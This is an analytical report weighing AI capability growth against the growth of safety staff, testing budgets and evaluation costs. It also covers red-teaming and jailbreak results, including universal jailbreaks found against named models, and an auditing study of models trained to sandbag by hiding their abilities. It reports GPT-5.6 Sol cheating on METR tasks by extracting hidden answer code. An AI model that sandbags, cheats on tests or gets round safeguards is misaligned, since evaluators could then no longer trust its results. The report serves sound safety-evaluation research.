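These numbers support Naam's view of how much AI can do today. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks, when METR's longest time horizons had already passed the 16 hours it could measure reliably. The numbers support him less clearly on growth. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could handle at that success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which means it grew at a rate of at least 3.3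 times a year. That is close to METR's slowest trend, though Naam's 80% standard is a better guide for work where failure has serious consequences.

### Which unit matters for safety work?

The time horizon has the most direct link to testing. If a model can carry out an attack that would take a person two weeks, an hour-long test may miss that ability, and testers have to read a much longer record of what the model did. But the length of a task is a poor guide to how many different dangers testers need to check. Finding prompts that get a model to explain how to make a poison may take the same amount of work whether the model's horizon is one hour or ten.

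A broad index such as Epoch's covers more abilities, but nobody knows how much safety work a point represents. If a model gained 15 points a year and every 10 points added the same number of new tests, the workload would grow linearly, and linear hiring could match it. If every 10 points instead doubled the number of tests, the workload would grow 2.8-fold each year, even though the index scores would be the same.

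The dispute over units is partly about which dangers matter. People who expect harm to come mainly from widespread use have reason to prefer measures of real work, like OpenAI's. Those who fear what a model might do during development care more about the most it can do under any conditions, because one success could be enough to cause harm.

Comparing the growth of the safety workforce with the growth of the work it must do avoids having to choose a scale for capability. A workforce growing at 21% a year doubles in about 3.6 years, which is roughly the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If holding Astra to a given standard takes more than about twice the work that GPT-4 took, and output per worker has not risen, then the workforce covered a smaller share of the work at the end of that period than at the start.

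### How many people work on AI safety?

McAleese counted the AI safety workforce in 2022 and again in 2025. His totals are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), and the last column shows the yearly growth they imply.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The growth column overstates the increase, because McAleese's later count includes more organisations and so picks up some people who were already there. He based his 21% curve for the trend over time on the 2025 list alone, which has 70 technical organisations (67 still active) with 604 FTEs between them. The number of organisations grew slightly faster, at 24% a year.

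The non-technical list has 49 organisations, and its growth picked up around 2023. McAleese fitted a straight line to it and describes the growth as about 30% a year, which must be an average because the percentage growth rate changes along a straight line. On his figures, non-technical staff grew faster than technical staff, even though their growth was linear and that of technical staff was exponential.

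McAleese had no record of how many people each organisation employed in earlier years, so he estimated its 2025 headcount and assumed it had been the same size since it started. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 technical safety staff in every year from 2010, and METR goes from zero to 31 in 2023 and stays there. The curve therefore shows when organisations started but almost nothing about how fast they hired.

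This probably understates growth, because it counts too many people in the early years. The method gives about 50 technical FTEs for 2015. A reader who was in the field at the time remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 is too high. Growth from 50 to 604 in ten years averages 28% a year, or 35% if the starting figure is 30. Both rates are higher than the fitted 21%, which also covers the slow years before 2015.

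The present-day numbers look low too. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical FTEs instead of the 10 on the list. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, against the 50 that McAleese counted, though some may have joined after his count. Several readers said he had missed Chinese groups and researchers who work on safety without calling it that. One noted that each new count had raised the figures for past years and suggested the real total might be 50% to 100% higher.

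Some errors also inflate the count. Apart Research, a small research organisation, appeared twice on the technical list until a reader noticed. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks in question.

An undercount affects the growth rate less than the total. If McAleese missed half the field every year, his percentage growth would still be right. It would be wrong if the part he missed grew at a different rate, and the largest undercount is probably at the large AI companies, which have been growing quickly.

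All this makes it impossible to tell whether technical staffing has grown linearly or exponentially in recent years. Suppose there were 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Linear growth would give 400 in 2023 and 500 in 2024, while exponential growth would give 378 and 476. These figures differ by about 5%, much less than the errors in the count. By 2035, however, linear growth would give 1,600 staff and exponential growth about 6,000. Anyone who projects that far is assuming one type of growth, because three years of data are too few to determine which is right.

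One commenter on McAleese's post thought the workforce that makes AI more capable had grown faster than the safety workforce, and inferred growth of 30 to 40% a year. The commenter cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, said that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and noted that the number of machine-learning papers was doubling every two years. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, so the estimate is reasonable, but it remains an inference because company totals include sales and support staff and some of the papers are about safety.

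### What happened at OpenAI in 2026?

The clearest recent figures come from OpenAI, which reports that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on Safety and Alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any of its major research areas. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

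At that pace, the total would grow by about 140% in a year, far above McAleese's 21%. There is good reason to doubt that the pace will last, since the increase followed an emergency and a company can move its existing researchers to safety only once. OpenAI did not give the starting number of workweeks, and a large percentage increase is easier to reach from a small base. The figure covers only documented work, so better record-keeping could also account for part of the rise.

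It has also become harder to say who at OpenAI is a safety researcher. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice president in July, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A count of people on the safety team, like McAleese's, would make little sense after such a merger. Workweeks are the better measure, as long as OpenAI defines safety work the same way each time.

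Headcount leaves out another fast-growing resource, the labour of AI systems. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. These figures cover all of OpenAI's researchers, not only those who work on safety, and they measure agent use rather than the research it produces. But if safety researchers use agents at anything like this rate, headcount captures a shrinking share of the resources going into safety work.

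### Budgets of the public testing bodies

Government testers have had no such growth. In October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published spending plans that give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years, 9% less than in 2025/26. DSIT (2025) says the money is to "maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, the 2029/30 budget would buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget.

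The department called its figures a guide and can move money between programmes, so AISI's budget may still rise. Its other plans suggest that the flat budget reflects its priorities, since funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which supports speculative science, rises from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. AISI also has resources outside its budget, including priority access to more than £1.5 billion of government-backed computing.

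The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Some sources put its budget at $10 million and others at $15 million. IFP, an American think tank, attributes the difference to a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which added about $5 million in each of 2025 and 2026.

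The same loan helps explain why two comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, which relays an Associated Press report from November, puts the American budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British one. The $10 million figure may now be the right one, because the 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September. If nothing has replaced the loan, the centre's funding has fallen by a third, although the White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

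The American centre's funding is also a poor measure of its output. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. It has no permanent head, and CNA, citing The Information, reports a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House.

METR, the best-known independent tester, does not seem to have grown much either. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it in 2026 as a 30-person nonprofit, and McAleese counted 31 people there the year before. Private philanthropy provides most of its money, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits. So the number of people who test models from outside, a small part of McAleese's 1,100, may be growing more slowly than the rest of the field.

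### Comparing the growth rates

The table gives the factor by which each quantity multiplies in a year. A factor of 1 means no growth.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon, slowest trend | 2019–2025 | 3.6 |
| METR's 50% time horizon, fastest trend | since 2024 | 17 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | since 2024 | none (adds 14 to 15 points a year) |
| Technical safety staff, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 1.21 |
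| All safety staff, from two separate counts | 2022–2025 | 1.40 |
| Capability staff, one commenter's inference | recent years | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| OpenAI's documented safety work | January–September 2026 | 2.4, if the pace lasted a year |
| AISI's planned budget | 2025/26 to 2026/27 | 0.91, then 1.00 |
| CAISI's funding, if nothing replaced its loan | fiscal 2026 to 2027 | 0.67 |

The claim that safety resources grow linearly does not hold for the field as a whole. McAleese's technical count already suggested faster-than-linear growth, and safety work at OpenAI grew faster in 2026 than his curve predicts. Public testing bodies fall short of even linear growth, because their budgets are flat or falling.

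The version of the argument that says safety staff grows exponentially, but more slowly than capability, holds if capability is measured by time horizon. Every estimate of growth in safety staff is well below METR's slowest trend, as is OpenAI's figure of 2.4. The comparison is meaningless on Epoch's index because that index has no growth factor.

Coverage need not fall when capability grows faster. If the time horizon grows eightfold a year and output per worker stays the same, an organisation that expanded its safety work as fast as OpenAI did in 2026 could keep up as long as the workload exponent was no higher than 0.41. The exponent in the worked example is much lower, at 0.09.

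## Does a more capable model take more work to test?

Nobody has measured the workload exponent for safety work as a whole. The best evidence covers only the computing power that a test uses. The exponent for that part is well above 0.41, the highest that even OpenAI's 2026 pace of growth could match. But computing power can grow without hiring, so this exponent doesn't measure how quickly the need for staff grows.

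### Longer tasks need more computing power

AI models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Most tests stop a model after a set number of tokens. A model that reaches the limit before finishing fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when the institute raised these limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on 398 tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. Each model had ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, and could keep submitting new answers. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model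 whether each answer was right. They also used earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking puzzles and from five models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network.

Larger token limits helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running code. About 8% of the hacking puzzles were solved only when the limit reached 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

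AISI then compared the tokens a task needs with the time it takes a skilled person. It used 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking puzzles, and took the cheapest successful attempt at each. The results follow a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^e

The exponent e is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, a task that takes people twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs 1.62 times as many. If the time horizon grows eightfold in a year, a task at the new horizon needs between 4.3 and 8 times as many tokens as one at the old horizon.

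The true exponent could be higher. AISI's data covers only tasks that some model had solved, so it leaves out long tasks that needed more tokens than the limit allowed. AISI also gives rough examples that imply a steeper rise: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week's work. A thousandfold increase in tokens for a sixtyfold increase in time would make the exponent about 1.7. These figures may be loosely rounded, and AISI has not yet published the full analysis. It also warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and that the relationship may not hold outside software and hacking.

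Whatever its exact value, this exponent measures computing power, not staff. A tester can raise a limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million by changing a setting and paying for the extra computing power. AISI's data therefore do not support the projection that coverage will collapse within a few years, which comes from using 0.7 as the workload exponent for staff.

### Small budgets hide part of the progress

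The token limit also affects how capable a model appears. On AISI's hacking puzzles, the best models' 80% time horizon was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The horizon grew sevenfold when the token budget grew twentyfold. Under the power law, it would have grown at least twentyfold if tokens had been the models' only limit. So the models failed many of the longer tasks for other reasons, and an even larger budget might not have helped with those tasks.

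Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget also changes the trend. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the horizon's growth trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. The two estimates cover different periods, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

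A testing team that never raises its token limit will therefore underestimate both how capable the newest models are and how quickly models are improving. Its costs will stay level, but its results will become less complete with each new generation.

### Who pays for the extra tokens?

If a test needs 4.3 to 8 times as many tokens each year, the price of a token has to fall by 77% to 88% a year to keep the cost of each attempt constant. Some AI prices have fallen faster. According to Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls ninefold to 900-fold a year, a cut of at least 89%.

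However, Cottier's figures describe the price of a fixed level of ability, such as matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions. Much of the saving comes from switching to newer, cheaper models that can do the same thing. A tester examining the newest model can't switch and has to pay whatever it costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents.

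Falling prices also make thorough testing more urgent, because an ability that appears only at a high budget today may be cheap enough for many people to use a year later. Cottier estimates that thorough, timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, and argues that without it, society will have little warning of which abilities are about to become widely available.

The cost of standard benchmark runs has not risen dramatically so far. In 2022, HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 language models, cost roughly $100,000, or $3,300 per model. More recently, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on jobs such as coding and using websites, cost about $40,000 for nine models, or $4,400 each. The two projects ran different tests, but their totals don't suggest that costs are multiplying every year.

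The leaderboard's figure is low partly because it covers only one run of each test. Agents' results vary between runs. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate can fall from 60% in a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running every test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to about $320,000.

Higher token limits make testing much more expensive. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking puzzles, with 50 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 18 billion tokens. At Opus 4.1's input price, testing one model would cost about $266,000. The real bill would differ because successful attempts stop early, output tokens cost more, and providers often discount repeated input. An institute with AISI's £60 million budget could afford several such tests a year, but most university groups couldn't.

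If AISI kept replacing the puzzles with longer ones as the horizon grew eightfold a year, and token prices stayed the same, the $266,000 test would cost between $21 million and $136 million after three years. Whether testers can keep up at high budgets therefore depends heavily on how the price of the newest models changes.

### Timing people on long tasks

A time horizon also requires human baselines, which are timed attempts by skilled people, and the work these take can't be reduced in the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first set, which had more than 800 attempts and took 2,529 hours, or about 63 working weeks. Nearly all of that time went into 558 of the attempts, because the other 249 were at tasks that take seconds. Only 286 of the 558 succeeded, an average of almost nine hours of work per success.

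*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on the method. On most of the longer tasks, outside professionals worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded the professionals' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for finishing and for working faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks, three or four times each. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the human time.

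The hours needed for a baseline grow in proportion to task length. Three attempts at a 16-hour task take 48 hours, and three attempts at a 128-hour task take 384. If half the attempts fail, as they did in METR's first set, getting three successes takes twice as long. Ten 128-hour tasks with three attempts each would take 3,840 hours, about 1.5 times as many as METR's entire first set.

Hiring more people doesn't shorten an individual attempt. Someone working 40 hours a week would need almost six months to finish a 1,024-hour task. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would nearly triple before they finished.

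METR has few tasks long enough for current models. Its January 2026 suite had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could already do almost all of it. Newsroom America describes the human times for the tasks METR added in November as estimates too.

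Errors in these estimates affect individual models' horizons more than the overall trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, each model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

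How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it, so a "16-hour task" is one that takes a particular kind of worker 16 hours. On a small set of problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

Human baselines are not essential to safety testing, though. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that do long tasks, found few benchmarks that report human times. To learn whether a model can break into a network, testers can watch it try. They need human times only to compare the result with those on other tasks or to project a trend.

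### How much can testers save?

A much smaller test can often rank models in nearly the same order. For benchmarks made of fixed questions, Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the ranking. One project reduced a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

Agent benchmarks shrink much less. The best method keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, on which 30% to 70% of past attempts succeeded, and cuts the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each task is a long run with a lot of randomness, so there are fewer tasks to drop and each one still takes a lot of work to run. Even a 3.5-fold saving would offset only seven to ten months of growth in token use if the horizon grows eightfold a year. No general method exists for shrinking tests that require training an AI system from scratch.

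A smaller test that ranks models correctly may still be a poor safety test. If only one task in 100 exposes a dangerous ability, a test without that task could produce the same ranking but fail to detect the ability.

Choosing better software can save more money than running smaller tests. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent cost $1,577 to run and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another, with a different model and different supporting software, cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. Testers who want to find out the most a model can do still have to try several setups, because they don't know in advance which will work best.

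Testers can also reuse tasks. METR kept 155 of its 170 original tasks when it enlarged its suite, although it had to revise 53 of them. But old tasks are less useful for finding a new model's limits once the best models can do nearly all of them. Sharing detailed results would also reduce the work. Hugging Face points out that AI companies, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same test on the same model because the first group published only a final score.

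If success rises smoothly with the number of tokens, testers could also measure it at small token budgets and extend the curve to forecast results at large ones. AISI is developing such methods but still lists the problem as an open question. Newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones did, so a forecast based on older models could be too low.

### When is it safe to stop?

Tests do not always have to get harder as models become more capable. Suppose a developer applies its strictest safeguards to any model that can carry out a full attack on a company network. Once a model does that in a test, the developer does not need a harder test to decide. McFadyen and colleagues note that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Under such a rule, the developer could automatically apply the safeguards to later models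 that are at least as capable, and testers could spend their time checking whether the safeguards work.

A threshold saves more testing work when a model is above it. One success with a small budget is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failure with the same budget doesn't show that it lacks the ability. Models just below a threshold take the most work, because testers have to keep raising the budget until more tokens stop helping. Developers could avoid some of this work by treating borderline models as dangerous, but they would then restrict some models that aren't dangerous.

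A threshold also applies only to the question it was written for. A more capable model may have new dangerous abilities, and someone has to devise new tests for them.

In some fields, more tokens make little difference. The table shows how much the average score rose when McFadyen and colleagues exceeded the token limits that testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical token limit | Raised limit | Gain in points |
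|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the typical token limits were already high. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million on them, performance rose by about 25%. HealthBench is the better example of a test that still takes little compute, since a token budget more than 600 times as large barely changed the score. The researchers caution that a different setup or grading method might have produced larger gains.

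Some safety tests probably resemble HealthBench. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a poison may depend mainly on what the model knows and whether it refuses, so a short conversation could be enough. If so, the test would need little more computing power as models' time horizons lengthen. Nobody seems to have measured this for the most dangerous subjects.

### How much of the work falls on people?

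The AISI experiment suggests that large increases in computing power need few extra staff. The paper has five authors, and its main experiment involved almost 24,000 attempts. Testing with ten times as many tokens would not have required ten times as many authors.

People still have to write the tasks, check that the scoring works and look for mistakes. On one airline customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing originally passed 38% of the tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to withdraw one setup because test data had leaked into it. This work grows with the number and complexity of tasks, but there is no published estimate of how fast.

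Even a small part of the work can eventually make up most of the total if it grows quickly. Suppose a testing team spends 10% of its time on human baselines, work that grows eightfold a year with the horizon, and 90% on work that stays the same. Its total workload would rise 1.7-fold in the first year, a workload exponent of about 0.26. In the second year, it would rise another 4.3-fold, an exponent of 0.70. The exponent keeps rising toward 1 as baselines take up more of the team's time.

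A team can avoid this by no longer measuring how long humans take on the tasks, the part of the work that grows fastest. METR has largely done so for its longest tasks, where it estimates human times instead. This keeps the workload manageable but lowers the standard of measurement. The coverage model holds that standard fixed, so replacing measured times with estimates counts as a loss of coverage even if METR tests as many models as before.

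## Can people find the flaws of a model more capable than they are?

The coverage model assumes that each extra tester adds some output, however capable the AI model is. But if people can no longer break an AI model or catch it misbehaving once it is more capable than they are, output per tester falls as capability rises, and hiring more people of the same ability does little to restore coverage.

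Test results may not show that this has happened, because a red team that finds nothing may have tested either a safe model or a dangerous one that it couldn't break.

### When is finding nothing good evidence?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early answer. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm, and several British industries already use them. The simplest kind for AI is the inability argument, which claims that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. To make this argument, a red team lists the ways users or the AI itself might cause a catastrophe and designs tasks that a model would need to be able to do to carry them out. The team then shows that the model fails those tasks even after being trained on them.

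The argument works only if the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at thinking of ways to cause harm. The team can miss some ways, but users and AI systems must not be much better at finding them. Clymer and colleagues expected this to be hard to justify. For example, users can connect a model to other software that makes it more capable, and a red team is unlikely to discover the best software for every task.

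Finding flaws depends on effort as well as skill. Users may collectively spend far more time than testers looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Hiring more testers can narrow that gap in time, but it does less to narrow a gap in skill.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If their red team would find such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If the team would find it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 47%, so they have learned almost nothing.

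Suppose each red-teamer has an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw. A team of 45 would find it 90% of the time. If a more capable model cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the team needs about 460 people to do as well. If nobody available would ever think of the right attack, no team is large enough. Real teams probably do worse than this calculation suggests, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

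Some researchers expected inability arguments to fail soon for a different reason, namely that models would pass the tests. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as predicting that these arguments would fail "over the next year". Models have since become much better at passing cybersecurity tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

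AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for this test. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it has to depend on its safeguards, and the red team's main job is to find a way past them.

### How attack success changes with the capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied whether a weaker attacker can get past a stronger model's safeguards. They paired language models as attackers and targets in more than 600 combinations, with 29 different targets. Each attacker tried to get its target to comply with 50 harmful requests, usually with up to 25 attempts per request, and a separate model judged the answers. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

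More capable attackers succeeded more often against the same set of targets. For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve, falling steeply once the target's capability passed the attacker's. The median trend is:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds) − 0.79

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 90% becomes 2.2. Panfilov and colleagues used this trend to forecast how a human red-teamer would do against future models. They assumed that the person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and never improve. Their equation gives these success rates:

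| Target's score on MMLU-Pro | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this forecast is right, output per red-teamer falls as models improve, and the coverage model was too optimistic in holding it constant. More effort could make up for some of the fall. If each request had an independent 11% chance of succeeding in every round of 25 attempts, about 90% of the requests would succeed within 20 rounds. With a 0.7% chance, that would take about 335 rounds. Extra rounds would not help with any requests that the target would never comply with.

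However, the attackers in the experiment were all language models, which imitated human red-teamers using four published methods. Those methods do not cover everything people try, and people also learn from earlier attempts, so they can reuse a trick that worked on one request for the next. The strongest attacking model scored only about 62% on MMLU-Pro, so the forecast for a person who scores 89.8% extrapolates well beyond the data.

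A knowledge test is also only a rough measure of skill at attacking or resisting attack. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness may matter, though a correlation can't establish that.

Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, which the researchers attributed to unusually heavy safety training. The forecast excludes these models, but they are evidence that a developer can make a model harder to attack without making it more capable.

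### Are newer models harder to break because they are more capable?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the human experts on its red team took to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two leading systems released six months apart. The first system took them about 10 minutes, because a publicly known attack worked, while the second took more than seven hours and required them to invent a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

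AISI attributes the roughly 40-fold increase mainly to the effort that companies put into safeguards, so it is weak evidence for the forecast that people will struggle against more capable models. AISI also compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with their resistance to human attackers in a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told a conference that more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but that the differences were small compared with the 40-fold change (full talk in Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*).

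Davies also said that his team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Capability cannot explain the difference, because the model was the same in both cases. Its developer had put more work into defending against biological misuse.

In Panfilov and colleagues' data, by contrast, the targets' capability explained most of the variation in how easy they were to break (R² of 0.83, without the four Llama models). Differences between the experiments could explain the different results. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from very small models to OpenAI's o3, and a relationship is easier to see across a wide range. Their attackers were also all less capable than the best targets, while AISI's human attackers may still have been at least as capable as the models they faced. If so, both results could be right, and capability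 might protect a model strongly only once it is more capable than its attackers.

The two explanations affect the resource-gap argument differently. If capability itself makes models harder to break, human red teams will find fewer flaws as models improve, but so will human criminals of similar skill. The danger would then come mainly from attackers who use capable AI systems, and red teams would need similar help. (A later section considers automated red teams.) If investment in safeguards is what matters, a longer search for flaws is a sign that the developer has protected the model well. Models without that investment will stay easy to break however capable they become.

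An expert who needs 10 minutes to break a system could break 48 in an eight-hour day. If each system took seven hours, the same expert could break only one. Better safeguards therefore make a model safer, but testers also need more time to find the flaws that remain.

Results from 2026 mostly support the investment explanation. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

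FAR.AI estimated that finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It spent more than $14,200 on each of the other two models without finding any. It says the weaknesses it found were preventable with existing engineering, and that some developers had already defended against them. The four models also differ in capability, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

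People could still break leading models in the spring of 2026. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI's staff had by then found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

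Six hours is slightly less than the seven AISI had needed for an earlier, less capable model, although that test covered biology instead of hacking. As Davies acknowledges, the time is only a rough measure of how well a model resists attack, because attackers improve along with defenders. AISI's team had two years of experience by late 2025 and uses automated tools, so an hour of its work in 2026 probably achieved more than an hour in 2024. If so, a model that took as long to break in 2026 as another did in 2024 had better safeguards.

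OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response to the jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

### Telling a safe model from an outmatched team

FAR.AI's failure to break two of the models is evidence about only some attacks. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate of such attempts is probably below 0.3%, but that figure covers only random combinations of the public techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Its search could have missed a new attack like the one AISI needed for its seven-hour success, no matter how long the search ran.

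Giving a team models with known problems can show what it would miss. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to hide their abilities, mixed them with harmless ones, and asked auditors to tell which were which. The auditors got only one of five right at first and two of five after further work. These were not frontier models, so even less capable models can be hard to audit if someone has trained them to deceive.

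Testers can more easily assess a model more capable than they are when the test has a definite goal. In Zero Energy, the model had to obtain a particular administrator's credential. AISI didn't need to be able to break into the network to check whether the model had succeeded. Human testers can therefore recognise some abilities that they don't have.

Testers may still misjudge how the model succeeded or how hard the test was. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Many safety questions also have no definite goal to check. To test whether a model would secretly sabotage a research project, for example, a tester needs to recognise sabotage in work they may not fully understand.

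### What happens when models cheat?

Tests become harder to interpret when models cheat. Cheating here means getting a better result by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

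| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

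Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a problem. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving such attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

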